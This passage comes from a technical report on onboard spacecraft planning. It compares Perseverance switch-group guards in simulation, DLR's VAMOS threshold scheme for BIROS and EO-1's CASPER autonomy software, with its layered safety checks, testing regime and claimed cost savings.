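| Always the largest version | About 0.25 per sol, or one in 4 sols | Not compared |
| Always the middle version | About 0.07 per sol, or one in 14 sols | Not compared |
| Fixed Point guard with the looser time check | About 0.04 per sol, or one in 25 sols | Not compared |
| Sol Wide guard with the looser time check | About 0.1 per sol, or one in 10 sols | Not compared |
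| Repeated runs, with a veto | Some | Not compared |
| Fixed Point guard with the strict time check | None | Well below the best |
| Sol Wide guard with the strict time check | None | Among the two best |
| Repeated runs from 15 minutes ahead, no veto | None | Among the two best |
| Repeated runs once the mosaic is next, no veto | None | Below the 15-minute method |

An earlier study had found that Curiosity lost about one mandatory activity every 90 sols. In simulation, always taking the largest version lost an average of 0.25 mandatory activities per sol, more than twenty times that rate, and always taking the middle version lost them at about six times that rate. Even with the largest version, at least three simulated sols in four had no losses, so the methods had to identify the minority of sols on which it would cause one.

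A scheduler that combined the looser time check with the Sol Wide guard lost more mandatory activities than one that always took the middle version and checked nothing in advance. It sometimes lost more when the rover began the sol with a fuller battery, because more of the larger versions passed the energy check and the faulty time check then let them block later work.

The strict Sol Wide guard and the repeated runs from 15 minutes ahead came closest to the all-knowing scheduler. The Sol Wide guard did so even though it needs only one scheduling run and a few numbers from the ground. The paper plots the scores against starting charge but doesn't give a figure for the remaining gap.

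The Fixed Point guard did much worse because it always checks the charge at the same clock time. The prediction of 60 percent at 12:01:40 assumes that the rover has just finished the mosaic. If the rover is 20 minutes ahead, it will have already finished the mosaic and moved on to later work, so its charge at 12:01:40 may be only 58 percent. The guard then blocks the larger mosaic even though the rover hasn't used more energy than planned. Since the rover needs to be ahead of schedule to take a larger mosaic, the guard blocks it in exactly the situations that switch groups are meant for.

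The Fixed Point guard did even worse with a nearly full battery, its score beginning to fall once the starting charge passed 80 percent of the maximum. A full battery can't store the energy saved when an activity ends early, so the charge at the checkpoint is no higher than predicted. The extra energy used by a larger mosaic then takes the charge below the limit.

Among the repeated-run methods, vetoes caused mandatory activities to be lost for the reason the designers had feared, especially on one sol type with very little spare time. Accepting the smallest mosaic was safe but missed some chances. The 15-minute method scored higher because starting earlier left more time to finish the runs.

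### What "none lost" depends on

No activity in the simulation ran longer than predicted. Under the bell curve, one activity in ten would have run over, or two to four per sol, but the program cut each of these back to its predicted length. Agrawal and colleagues did this to avoid counting losses unrelated to switch groups.

The perfect scores are less impressive because activities in the simulation never run longer than predicted. A schedule that has room for every mandatory activity at its predicted length will therefore nearly always have room for them in practice. On Mars, the rover might run the largest mosaic at noon and then have a drive take 20 minutes too long, after it has already used the time and energy that the smallest mosaic would have saved. The simulation is better evidence against the methods that failed than for those that scored perfectly, since the failed methods lost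 mandatory work even under these favorable conditions.

The tests also used only one switch group per plan, while the mission team wanted several. Groups can share the Fixed Point guard's energy account, as the deduction of leftover energy shows, but Agrawal and colleagues list support for several groups as future work. Someone would also have to decide which activity gets the spare energy first. With repeated runs, each extra group of three versions could add up to three more runs before its activity begins.

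The half point for a middle version and the full point for the largest were only a way to compare methods. They don't measure what scientists would learn from twelve more images, or whether the same 300 seconds would be better used for something else.

Agrawal, Chi and colleagues (2021) published a journal version under the same title, with two more authors. By then the question was no longer about the algorithms themselves but about whether the mission would use them.

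### Built into the rover and left off

In February 2022, Gaines listed switch groups among the kinds of activity the planner could handle. A few months later, Gaines and colleagues wrote that the scheduler supported them but did not say which of the remedies the flight version used. They planned to introduce switch groups in a later phase, along with optional and expanding activities.

The plan had narrowed by the time the rover began using its planner. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) says the upcoming second release would add optional or expanding activities, but doesn't mention switch groups as part of that release. By March 2025, Waldram reported, the mission had decided to leave switch groups off permanently.

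In the usefulness ranking by Hazelrig and colleagues, switch groups came eleventh of 16. Optional activities came seventh, preferred start times eighth and expanding activities twelfth.

The team judged that switch groups, like the other unused features, were not useful enough to justify the work of testing and rehearsing them. Parjan and Gaines report that for the first release alone, the team ran 32 sets of tests to show that the software met 154 requirements. For each set, the testers and software engineers reviewed the proposed cases, ran them in simulation, checked the results for unexplained behavior and presented a report for approval. Switch groups would have required tests of every version and of the rule for choosing among them, in plans where the scheduler could already move other activities.

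The daily work would also have grown. A group of three mosaics needs three checked command sequences, although the rover runs only one of them. With either guard, the ground system would have to compute new limits for each plan, and operators would need to understand why the rover had taken the smaller mosaic on a day when the battery looked full.

Optional activities offer much of the same benefit more simply. Instead of using a switch group, the team can make the smallest mosaic mandatory and put the other twelve images in an optional activity. The scheduler places the optional activity after all the mandatory work, so it needs no guard. The team writes two sequences, and the rover runs both if the optional one fits. Since nearly all optional activities run on Mars, the team would usually get all sixteen images.

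The substitute has drawbacks. The optional images may come hours after the first four, when the light has changed, and the camera mast may need heating again. Some activities can't be divided, such as a measurement that must run without a break. For those, a switch group would guarantee a short measurement while letting the rover choose a longer one, which two separate activities could not do. Neither Waldram nor Hazelrig and colleagues say how often the team wanted such a choice, but the ranking suggests that it wasn't often enough.

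Nothing published since March 2025 suggests that the mission has changed its mind. Chien's account of the planner's first two years, through late September 2025, discusses optional activities but not switch groups. Hazelrig and colleagues had already reported that development and testing of the planner's flight software had ended, so the mission would have to restart that work before it could enable switch groups.

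## Preparing whole timelines and the readings that activate them

Perseverance's team never switched on the feature that would have let the rover choose between versions of one activity. In VAMOS, an experiment that DLR designed for its BIROS satellite, the satellite's main task is to make that kind of choice, and ground software does most of the preparation. The satellite receives a basic timeline, optional extensions, and the highest telemetry readings at which it may add each extension. Shortly before an extension is due to start, the satellite checks its readings against those limits. It activates the extension if the readings are within the limits and discards it otherwise.

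BIROS was one of two satellites in FireBird, a DLR mission that watched for forest fires and other hot spots from about 500 kilometers up. The other, TET-1, had four ground contacts a day during the mission, according to *Attitude Control on TET-1 and BIROS* (Hoffmann, Terzibaschian and colleagues, 2023). Reacting to an event from the ground takes at least two contacts, so if the four are evenly spaced, the reaction comes 6 to 12 hours after the event.

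### Timelines in blocks

A timeline extension typically holds the commands for one more image, often one that a customer requested but that didn't fit the ground's worst-case forecast. The ground system derives the extensions and their limits from such requests automatically, so adding another takes operators little work. Extensions can also change how the satellite sends data home. For example, if part of the memory is about to overflow, the satellite could choose a version of the next downlink that empties that part first.

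BIROS can't insert new commands into a timeline that is already on board, so its designers divided the timeline into separate blocks, each of which must be consistent on its own. The satellite might run block 1, then either 2a or 2b, then either 3a or 3b, where 3b repeats everything in 3a and adds an image.

For each block, Wörle and Lenzen have the ground send an identifier, the start and end times, and a list of checks. A check consists of a time, the memory address of a telemetry value, and the highest value allowed. The block runs only if it passes every check. The onboard program, OBoTiS (Onboard Timeline Selection), shares the satellite's payload computer with other software and has to finish within a fixed amount of computing time, so the designers left all the forecasting to the ground.

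### The threshold rule

The ground has to choose a limit that leaves enough room for everything still to come. It forecasts how full the memory will be for the rest of the timeline, with the extension included, and finds the moment when the least space is left. The space left at that moment is the smallest remaining availability, which is negative if the forecast goes over the limit. The rule is then:

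threshold = predicted value at decision time + smallest remaining availability with the extension included

Suppose the memory holds 100 units, and the forecast is for 60 units in use at decision time and a later peak of 85 before the next downlink. An extension that adds 10 units would raise the peak to 95, leaving 5 units free, so its threshold is 60 + 5 = 65. An extension that adds 20 units would raise the peak to 105, which is 5 over capacity, so its threshold is 60 − 5 = 55. A ground planner using only the forecast would have had to leave out the larger extension.

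The table shows what happens at three possible readings if the ground has offered the two extensions as alternatives.

| Reading at decision time | Later peak without an extension | Later peak with the extension of 10 | Later peak with the extension of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 85: allowed | 95: allowed |
| 58 | 83 | 93: allowed | 103: rejected |
| 70 | 95 | 105: rejected | 115: rejected |

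At a reading of 70, the memory has 30 units free, but the basic timeline will need 25 of them, so the satellite rejects even the smaller extension.

The threshold doesn't depend on the predicted 60, because it is the limit of 100, minus the 25 units that the timeline will still add, minus the 10 for the extension. If the ground had predicted 70 at decision time and a peak of 95, the smaller extension would have left −5 units, and its threshold would still be 65. This independence from the prediction helps at the start of a new planning period, when the ground doesn't know exactly how full the memory will be.

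It also means the ground doesn't need a separate threshold for every possible history. The memory reading is lower if the satellite skipped or deleted an earlier image, and higher if an image compressed badly. Ten extensions need only ten memory thresholds, however many combinations of them the satellite could run.

The rule is exact only for quantities that simply add up, so it suits memory well. The ground can treat a battery the same way by counting the missing charge, but, as on Perseverance, energy saved early no longer helps once the battery is full.

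The reading also does not correct errors in the rest of the forecast. If later images take up 30 units instead of 25, a satellite that accepted the smaller extension at a reading of 65 will go over the limit by 5. Ground planners therefore still need to leave some margin, but only for what happens after the decision.

### Working down the list of requests

A threshold has to protect later images that matter more, as the guards designed for Perseverance protect later mandatory work. The ground system does this by starting with an empty timeline and adding requests in order of priority, with downlinks first. For each request, it goes through five steps:

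1. It discards the request if it overlaps a more important one that starts at the same time or later.
2. It sets the decision time to one second before the request is due to start.
3. It adds the request to the forecast, even if the forecast then exceeds the limit, and finds the smallest remaining availability of each resource.
4. It calculates the thresholds with the rule above.
5. It keeps the request in the forecast for the less important requests that follow, unless the request overlaps a more important one.

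The first step is necessary because the satellite decides on each block just before that block starts. Suppose an important image runs from 12:05 to 12:10 and a minor one from 12:00 to 12:06. The satellite would decide on the minor image first, and accepting it would block the important one, so the ground drops the minor image. If the important image starts first, the ground can keep both, and the satellite takes the minor one only if it has rejected the important one. Since at most one of them can run, the fifth step leaves the minor image out of the forecast.

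Suppose the two extensions in the memory example are separate images that don't overlap. The image of 10 units comes first, and the image of 20 comes a little later but still before the peak. If the later image is more important, the ground includes it in the forecast before calculating the earlier image's threshold. The forecast peak is 105 without the earlier image and 115 with it, so the earlier image's threshold falls from 65 to 45. At a reading of 50, the satellite skips the earlier image and saves the space for the more important one. If the earlier image were more important, its threshold would stay at 65.

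This protection can waste space. At a reading of 58, the satellite rejects the image of 10 units because 58 is above its maximum of 45. If nothing changes before the next decision, it also rejects the image of 20, whose maximum is 55. The satellite then takes neither image, although the smaller one would have fitted. The same happens at any reading above 55 and up to 65. The satellite can't detect this waste, because each check compares one reading with one maximum. Saving the space is sometimes right, since the satellite may delete a useless image before the second decision and free enough memory for the important image of 20.

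Wörle and Lenzen wanted to use the satellite's resources as fully as a more complex onboard planner would. The example shows that the rule can fall short of this goal when a large, important image competes with a small one. They report no simulation or measurement of how often this would happen.

### Filling in a template after an event

On its own, OBoTiS can only run blocks that came from the ground. A second component, OBETTE (On Board Event Triggered Timeline Extension), creates new ones. When software on the satellite detects something worth another look, OBETTE copies a command template, fills in the time and viewing angle for the new image, and calculates the block's threshold. It then passes the block to OBoTiS, which checks it like any other. The designers also considered giving the satellite a list of templates to choose from, depending on the type of event.

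The ground can't calculate a threshold for an event that hasn't happened yet, so it sends two forecasts for the whole period, one of the predicted values and one of the remaining availability. All event images have the same fixed priority, and the forecasts include every ground-prepared extension that ranks above them. At decision time, the satellite looks up both forecasts, subtracts the new image's resource use from the availability, and adds the result to the predicted value. If the predicted value is 60, the availability is 15 and the image uses 10 units, the threshold is 60 + 15 − 10 = 65, the same as if the ground had prepared the image.

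The satellite may have to decide on the new image early. If the image overlaps a less important block, the satellite decides one second before the decision on that block, so that it can still discard the block. If the image overlaps a more important block whose decision comes later, the satellite drops the image.

The events would come from the satellite's fire detector and from an image-analysis experiment that Goetz, Huber and von Schoenermark planned for the same computer (*VIMOS*, 2013). Their software would look for floods by comparing a new image with a stored one of the same place. If it found severe flooding, it would send VAMOS a request for another image on the next pass. They chose the Okavango delta in Botswana as one test site because it floods every year and they could check their results against a local research institute's water measurements.

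The same software would detect clouds, and in this case VAMOS needs no template. If an image is useless, the satellite deletes it and the memory reading falls, so an extension that would have failed its check may now pass. Because deletion is irreversible, Goetz and colleagues made the test cautious. The software divides the image into quarters and requests deletion only if the share that is almost certainly cloud is above a set level in all four.

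OBETTE loosens the restriction to approved options. With OBoTiS alone, an operator could in principle read every command before uplink, but with OBETTE the image analysis determines where the camera points and when. Approving the template therefore means checking that it is safe for every time and angle the software might fill in. People still decide what kind of image the satellite may take, how important it is and how many resources must be left for other work. A false alarm would waste an image and some memory, and might displace a less important request, but it couldn't make the satellite take an unapproved kind of action.

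How much time OBETTE saves depends on how fast the satellite can turn. BIROS moves over the ground at about seven kilometers a second, so to photograph a fire again on the same pass, it would have to turn back within a minute or two. The satellite carried experimental wheels for turning faster. Wörle and Lenzen's fallback is to wait until the fire next comes into view, but near the equator this won't happen on the next orbit. Earth's rotation carries the fire about 2,600 kilometers to the side during the 95-minute orbit, which puts it below the satellite's horizon. The next chance may come some twelve hours later, and by then operators on the ground could have sent the commands.

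### An urgent event that comes too late

A threshold can reserve space only for images that the ground knew about or that rank above event images. Suppose 30 units of memory are free for extra images, and the ground has prepared a low-priority image of 10 units at 12:00 and a medium-priority image of 20 units at 12:30. Both fit, so the satellite takes the first. At 12:10 it detects a fire and takes an image of it, which ranks above both and uses another 10 units. Only 10 units remain at 12:30, so the satellite rejects the medium-priority image.

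The satellite has taken the least important image and lost a more important one. If it had known about the fire at noon, it would have skipped the low-priority image, and the other two would have filled the 30 units exactly. Wörle and Lenzen call this an inevitable drawback of letting unimportant extensions run while more important events may still occur. The ground could avoid it by always reserving some space for events, but that space would go unused on a day without fires, and unused space was one of the two problems VAMOS was meant to solve.

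If events had different priorities, the ground would have to send a separate forecast of remaining availability for each priority level, and an early low-priority event could still take the space needed by a later, more urgent one. So the designers gave all events the same priority. They hoped a faster chip on a later satellite could recalculate the forecasts on board, which would allow several priorities.

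### Plans for testing, and no published results

The designers wanted to introduce VAMOS in stages, the first to choose among prepared blocks and the second to create images after a fire. Changing VAMOS in orbit would have meant uploading new software for the whole payload computer, so they preferred to install every stage before launch and leave each one switched off until it was needed. Each stage would at first only log what it would have done. People on the ground would compare the log with other telemetry and with what their own planning system would have decided. If the log matched, VAMOS would control the satellite during limited campaigns. It would enter routine use only if the satellite's main users agreed that it was worthwhile.

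Although the onboard program is simple, Wörle and Lenzen expect a system like VAMOS to need more development and testing before launch than a purely ground-based one. The ground planner still has to do its old job, but it must also produce extensions, thresholds and forecasts that the satellite can use, and engineers have to show that the ground and onboard parts work together. The designers thought this was worth the effort because the other ways to react quickly, relay satellites or a dense network of ground stations, would probably cost too much for a scientific mission.

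BIROS reached orbit on 22 June 2016, and the FireBird mission ended in December 2020. DLR doesn't appear to have published any results from VAMOS in orbit, or to have confirmed that it ever activated an extension there. DLR's *Publications*, which lists papers by its mission planning group up to 2025, includes three on VAMOS, all from 2013 and 2014. DLR's *FireBird*, the mission's web page, lists autonomous mission planning among the BIROS experiments but gives no outcome. eoPortal's *BIROS (Bi-spectral InfraRed Optical System)* does report a result for another experiment, an autonomous navigation test that ended in December 2016 with an approach to 30 meters.

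Later descriptions don't settle the matter. Maderna and Giordana (2023), in *Proactive-reactive on-board planning for complete goal-oriented automation*, write that DLR implemented VAMOS as part of the mission, but they describe only its design before criticizing planners that merely react to events. DLR may have run VAMOS without publishing the results, or never switched it on, so the lack of results doesn't show that it failed. An earlier DLR design for extending a timeline on board the BIRD satellite was not tested in space, because BIRD was already in orbit and the team could not integrate the software.

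## Approving observation requests on Earth Observing-1

On Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), people approved far less detail than VAMOS would have required. They chose the places to photograph, ranked them, and checked a model of how the satellite works. NASA's onboard software, called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, then worked out which commands to send to the instruments, the data recorder and the wheels that turn the satellite, and when.

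NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000 to test new cameras from an orbit 705 kilometers up. The autonomy experiment relied on one of them, Hyperion, which photographed strips of land 7.7 kilometers wide and 42 kilometers long in 220 bands of visible and infrared light. The autonomy software wasn't ready until after launch, so its designers had to fit it onto a computer already on board, the data recorder's 12-megahertz processor, which ran at less than a tenth of the clock speed of the Perseverance rover's processor.

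The software has three parts. The first looks for events such as eruptions or floods in new images. The second, CASPER, is the onboard planner. The third, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), carries out the plan.

### From one image to the next

JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* uses an example about Mount Etna to explain how the parts work together. In the example, the ground has already sent a list of volcanoes ranked by priority.

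1. CASPER schedules an image of Etna, and SCL sends the commands that take it.
2. The processor reads part of the image back from the recorder. It can handle only 12 of the 220 bands, six of which it uses to detect clouds.
3. The analysis software counts the hot pixels and compares the total with an earlier image.
4. If there is fresh lava, the satellite sends the image to Earth. If there is none, the software requests the next target on the list.
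5. CASPER adds the request to its plan and repairs any conflicts this causes.
6. SCL turns the new plan into commands, and the cycle begins again.

*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes an example in which fresh lava triggers a request for another image of the same volcano. If the volcano is quiet, the satellite doesn't send the image to the ground. In both cases, people had decided beforehand what the software should look for and what it should request in response.

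The analysis mostly compares the brightness of each pixel in a few bands with fixed thresholds. An eruption typically covers only 5 to 30 of the roughly 262,000 pixels the software examines, so the satellite can send just those pixels and their locations if the scientists don't need the whole image.

### Repairing a plan

Unlike Perseverance's planner, CASPER can revise activities it has already placed in the plan. It adds a new request even if doing so breaks a rule, then fixes the conflicts one at a time. It can move, add or delete an activity, or plan it in more or less detail.

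*Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, gives the example of a plan that needs more recorder memory than the satellite has. Suppose there is room for five images before the next downlink, and the new request is for a sixth. CASPER could postpone one image until after the downlink, delete one, or add an activity that frees memory. If a postponed image's new time clashes with a turn toward another target, CASPER has to repair that conflict too. It stops when no conflicts are left. The final plan obeys the rules but may not be the best one, because the team removed CASPER's optimizing functions to make the program small enough to fly.

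Memory also limited how far ahead CASPER could plan. One observation involves 78 activities, such as warming a heater or opening a cover, and the satellite made about 100 observations a week. A detailed plan for a week would have needed about 224 megabytes, but CASPER had 32. The designers therefore had it plan the week in outline and fill in the details only for the next day or less.

Even then, CASPER took about eight minutes to plan each observation, according to Sherwood, Chien and colleagues in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*. To save computing time, the team replaced many flexible intervals with fixed ones. For example, if a camera heater needed 30 to 60 seconds, CASPER could always allow 60. Perseverance's planner was built to recover this kind of unused time, but the EO-1 team accepted the loss because the processor was too slow.

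### What the ground had to send

CASPER couldn't calculate when the satellite would pass over a volcano or how far it would have to turn to photograph it. Software on the ground did this for every target of interest, and operators sent the results up as a table. For each possible target, the satellite needed:

- the times at which it would pass overhead;
- the values for turning toward the target;
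- a priority;
- the instrument settings and the type of analysis to run.

The spacecraft also needed a list of the times when it could contact ground stations. Operators could predict the orbit roughly a week ahead, but the precise pointing values depended on a forecast for the next day. They could therefore send a week's requests at once, but had to update the times and pointing values, probably every day.

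Calculating the turns in advance was difficult because each turn depends on where the satellite was pointing before, and CASPER could change the order of the images. With ten targets, direct turns between them would have needed 90 sets of values, one for each ordered pair. Rabideau, Chien and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement in *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, in which the satellite points straight down after every image. Ten targets then need only ten turns out and ten back, whatever the order. The speed of the reaction wheels also depends on earlier turns, so the designers had the wheels reset before and after each image. The satellite made some unnecessary movements as a result, but the designers didn't expect these to matter much.

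The satellite could observe only the places in its table of targets. If it detected a flood, it could request an image of the neighboring area to see how far the water had spread, but only if the ground had supplied overflight times and pointing values for that area. Unlike some newer satellites, it couldn't pick a new place by itself. It also couldn't correct its own orbit. Engineers wrote the commands for orbit corrections, and the ground planner reserved time for them.

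People didn't always choose the individual requests either. For hundreds of EO-1's observations, scientists set rules for making requests, and software handled both the requests and the planning. *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, by Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, describes a network in which alerts from other satellites and from instruments on the ground triggered these requests. For Kilauea in Hawaii, which is active much of the time, a volcanologist might require several systems to report activity with high confidence. For a quieter volcano such as Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion, one uncertain alert might be enough. A ground program then checked whether the image would fit into the schedule and sent up the request. The satellite could still reject it if it had less memory than expected on the ground or had already scheduled an image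 of its own.

### Safety checks at four levels

Operators approved requests without seeing the final commands, so the mission needed other ways to stop harmful commands. The designers put checks at four levels wherever they could. The table shows these checks for two of the hazards that the satellite's engineers identified.

| Level | An instrument stays on too long and overheats | An instrument faces the Sun |
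|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Checks that a command to switch off follows each command to switch on, within the time limit | Checks where the satellite is pointing whenever the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans the two commands as a pair, within the limit | Plans turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Switches the instrument off if it has been on too long | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
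| Original flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into a safe mode if it points near the Sun with the covers open |

For Hyperion, the time limit was 19 minutes. SCL also checked the satellite's condition just before sending each command, for instance whether the battery had enough charge.

These levels weren't fully independent. The team used a program to generate some of SCL's checks from CASPER's model, which kept the two consistent but could also copy mistakes from the model into the checks. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) includes an example in which the text says that Hyperion's cover must be open for a calibration, but both the model and the check generated from it require the cover to be closed. The text may be wrong, since some calibrations need darkness, but if the model had been wrong, the generated check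 would have contained the same mistake.

The original flight software was a more independent safeguard, because other engineers had written it before the experiment existed. It treated commands from SCL exactly like commands from the ground and could reject either. But Cichy and colleagues call this fault protection "not foolproof", and the team tried never to rely on it.

Two simpler precautions limited the damage that the new software could do. It ran on the recorder's processor, so if it crashed, the spacecraft would normally lose some images but its main flight computer would keep running. All the software's commands passed through a single connection, which operators could switch off.

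Safety checks also used scarce computing time. SCL originally had many more of them, but in early tests they delayed urgent commands, so instruments switched on late and stayed on too long. The team had to cut back the model that contained the checks.

### Testing the model and the software

Approving requests made sense only if CASPER's and SCL's models of the satellite were right. The team built the models from EO-1's operating procedures, then had CASPER plan observations the satellite had already made. If CASPER put two commands in a different order than the operators had, the model might be missing a rule. Engineers who had run the satellite for three years reviewed the models, and specialists in each subsystem listed the ways the software might cause harm.

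The next step was to test the software in simulation. Cichy and colleagues counted 36 conditions that could vary, such as how full the recorder was or when a target came into view. Even with one normal and one faulty value for each, there are 2³⁶ (about 68 billion) combinations. At three hours per test, one computer would need more than 20 million years to try them all. JPL counted 38 conditions, which gives about 270 billion combinations.

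The team therefore started from a typical week of operations and varied it. For each condition, engineers defined a normal value, a range of unusual but acceptable values, and extreme values that would probably cause a failure. They used four kinds of test:

- **Baseline tests** ran the typical week unchanged.
- **Coverage tests** changed one condition at a time, or two together, while the others stayed normal. With four abnormal values for each of 38 conditions, changing one at a time takes only 152 tests.
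- **Random tests** drew many values at once from bell curves centered on the normal ones. About 95 percent of the values were normal or acceptable, though the team also made sets that favored the extremes.
- **Environmental tests** changed conditions while the plan was running, to imitate faults and other surprises.

Each test covered seven days of operations. The software passed if it broke no safety or operating rule, even if it missed an image. A simulator on ordinary workstations checked the plans against CASPER's own model, so it could not reveal a mistake in that model. The team therefore added a separate safety monitor, written without any knowledge of the CASPER and SCL models. It read the actual commands and checked only for violations of the safety and operating rules.

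A new version could fly only after it had run without a known failure for one simulated year on workstations, one month on computers with the flight operating system, and one week on copies of the flight hardware. The copies couldn't run faster than real time, which helps explain why only a week was required on them. In the first six months, the team simulated more than six years of operations. Chien and colleagues report that a version typically needed about 100 full tests, or several hundred runs including those used to investigate and correct problems. Testing each version took weeks or months.

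A simulated year is a fairly modest requirement. Even if 52 separate weeks pass without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5 or 6 percent a week, at 95 percent confidence. The tests included more problems than a normal week would, so the rate in orbit was probably lower. They could still miss a failure that needed three or four unusual conditions at once, and the mission relied on the original flight software to handle such failures.

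EO-1's team concentrated on safety because it had little time or money for testing, and losing an image mattered much less than losing the satellite. Perseverance's team instead tested its planner against a list of requirements.

The team was also cautious in its tests with the satellite. In July 2003, CASPER ran on a computer on Earth, and the satellite executed the commands it had produced. The team uploaded the full software the next month. It could send only about 300 kilobytes a day, so Tran and colleagues compressed the software from 9 megabytes to 1.5, which cut the upload time from about 30 days to 5. In January 2004, the software took its first science image, and in April it analyzed an image and requested another for the first time.

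By May 2004, the software had passed its 20 official flight experiments, which required it to complete each of four tasks five times: planning and taking an image, sending data to Earth, deciding which data to keep, and choosing a new image after analyzing an earlier one. The deadlines were generous, since the satellite had two weeks to take a requested image and only one of the five follow-up images had to come within 48 hours.

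People still checked requests before sending them. According to Rabideau and colleagues, these checks included running the selected observations on a ground testbed. The satellite also recorded which conflicts CASPER had repaired and how, so engineers could replay its decisions on Earth.

### In routine use

The software became EO-1's main operations system in November 2004 and stayed in use until NASA retired the satellite in spring 2017. An early paper, *Realtime Decision Making on EO-1 Using Onboard Science Analysis* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues), reported about 150 images that the software had planned and 13 cases in which it analyzed an image and triggered another observation. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007) reported more than 11,000 such images and 1,500 such cases.

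By 2007, there had been about one onboard response for every seven images. The ground had requested most of the other images, and CASPER's job was to fit them into a safe plan. The satellite planned its own activities all the time but changed targets on its own much less often.

The software took about an hour to analyze an image and respond, according to Tech Briefs. Under the old system, scientists had to wait for a downlink, and then often several days for someone to ship the data tapes from the ground station. If the image showed something interesting, they requested another image at the next weekly meeting. Once the commands for a day were on board, changing them usually wasn't worth the risk.

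An hour was fast enough to choose a different target on a later orbit. As with BIROS, speed mattered less for a second look at the same place, because the satellite first had to pass over it again. Between the equator and 45 degrees of latitude, EO-1 had about five daytime chances to photograph a place every 16 days, or about one every three days. Night passes, which are useful for spotting lava, roughly doubled the number of chances. EO-1 contacted the ground about eight times a day, so a faster ground system could often have requested the second image in time. Much of the old delay came from shipping tapes and waiting for meetings, which the mission could have reduced without putting a planner on board.

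In published examples, the software tracked a rare monsoon flood on the Diamantina River in Australia. The first image showed the river dry, another two weeks later showed a large flood, and two more showed the water receding. The software also followed the freezing of Round Lake in Minnesota by dividing the number of ice pixels by the total number of ice and water pixels. In an image of Kilauea from 24 January 2004, it marked hot areas that scientists could compare with the local observatory's map of the active lava.

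These are successes, so they are a poor guide to how often the software missed something. When the team tried the flood detection method on older images, it noticed that clouds or heavy smoke could make detection fail.

Clouds were a problem for ordinary images as well. JPL notes that they cover more than half of the Earth's surface at middle latitudes at any time, and estimates that deleting cloudy images and photographing other targets would double the number of usable images. That is true if the recorder or the downlink is the bottleneck, but the satellite has to take about twice as many images to fill the same downlink with clear ones, because the replacements are just as likely to be cloudy. EO-1 could take only one or two images per orbit, so the gain would often have been smaller.

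### What the mission saved

JPL reports that EO-1's yearly costs fell from $3.6 million in fiscal year 2005 to $1.6 million in 2006, and attributes about $1 million of the reduction to the autonomy software. Steve Chien, who led the experiment, told SpaceNews that the lower costs had probably led NASA to extend the mission to October 2007.

In *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations*, Sherwood and colleagues break down the $1 million. The flight operations team estimated the cost of running the satellite with and without the software, assuming about 100 observations a week in both cases.

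| Yearly cost | Without the software | With the software | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and writing command sequences | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Observation planning | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

In the first four months of fiscal year 2006, the team kept to the lower budget and met its science targets, which supported the estimate. In *Operational Lessons Learned*, Sherwood and colleagues report a larger saving, with annual labor costs for the ground operations team falling from $2.5 million to $1 million. That figure includes automating the ground system and evidently covers a wider range of work.

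Only part of the $1 million comes from planning on board. The software package included ASPEN, a planner that runs on the ground and shares its core program with CASPER. ASPEN took over choosing the observations and scheduling the downlinks, turns and wheel commands, all of which people had done by hand. CASPER and SCL took over the later steps of building the detailed plan, issuing the commands and changing the plan after an image.

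The $420,000 saved on observation planning came from automating parts of the selection, mainly with ASPEN. Some of the other $600,000 came from drafting the basic schedule and assigning ground stations, which also happened on Earth. The rest came from no longer having to write and send detailed command sequences. The satellite needed only a short file of requests, which the ground system could send automatically, so the mission could also cut its weekend staff.

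Planning on board therefore accounts for at most about $600,000 a year of the savings, and probably much less. The published figures don't allow a more exact division. Even the savings on command sequences didn't strictly require an onboard planner. In the test of July 2003, CASPER had produced working commands on a ground computer, and the mission could have automated that process and sent the commands to the spacecraft. The figures also cover only yearly running costs, not the cost of developing the software.

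The experiment's larger claims of value depend on how one measures science. Sherwood and colleagues report that the satellite collected 97,350 megabytes of data on volcanoes, ice and floods but had to send down only 837, because it could keep just the useful parts. They describe this as a more than hundredfold increase in science per unit of data. The increase came from using far less of the downlink to report the events the satellite found, not from observing a hundred times as many, so it is valuable only if the mission has something else to send.

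They then assume, conservatively in their view, that the software made the science ten times as valuable. EO-1 sold about eight images a day for at least $1,000 each, or $2.4 million a year, so a tenfold increase would add $21.6 million a year. Over five years, that comes to $108 million of the $115.5 million they say the software could save, but nobody would have paid the mission that $108 million. The remaining $7.5 million is the estimated reduction in operating costs, including savings from automation on the ground.

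## Deciding how many alternatives to prepare

The planner on Earth Observing-1 worked out its own commands after each image, so operators didn't have to write one set of steps for an erupting volcano and another for a quiet one. If a spacecraft can only run steps written on the ground, operators have to write and check both sets. Their work grows with every contingency branch, which is a point in a plan where the next steps depend on what the spacecraft observes.

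A plan without branches can waste a lot of time. Sojourner, the small rover that NASA landed on Mars in 1997, followed a list of timed commands and had to wait for a new list after a serious failure. Horstmann and Zilberstein (2003), in *Automated Generation of Understandable Contingency Plans*, cite an estimate that failed plans left the rover idle for 50 to 70 percent of its time. A plan with a branch for every possible event would avoid those waits, but no team could write and check one in a day.

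### The best plan with a limited number of branches

In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith (2003) look for the plan with the highest expected reward among those with at most k branches, where the team sets k. With k = 0, the plan is a fixed sequence. With no limit, it is a full policy, which specifies an action for every situation the spacecraft might meet.

A full policy always does at least as well as a smaller plan, because the rover doesn't have to use the extra branches. Meuleau and Smith, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, still give three reasons for keeping rover plans simple. Scientists and operators have to understand a plan and be able to change it. Engineers have limited time to simulate it with detailed models of light, energy, heat and terrain. The plan also has to be small enough to send by radio and store in the rover's memory, which is the only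 one of the three constraints that better radios and computers would ease.

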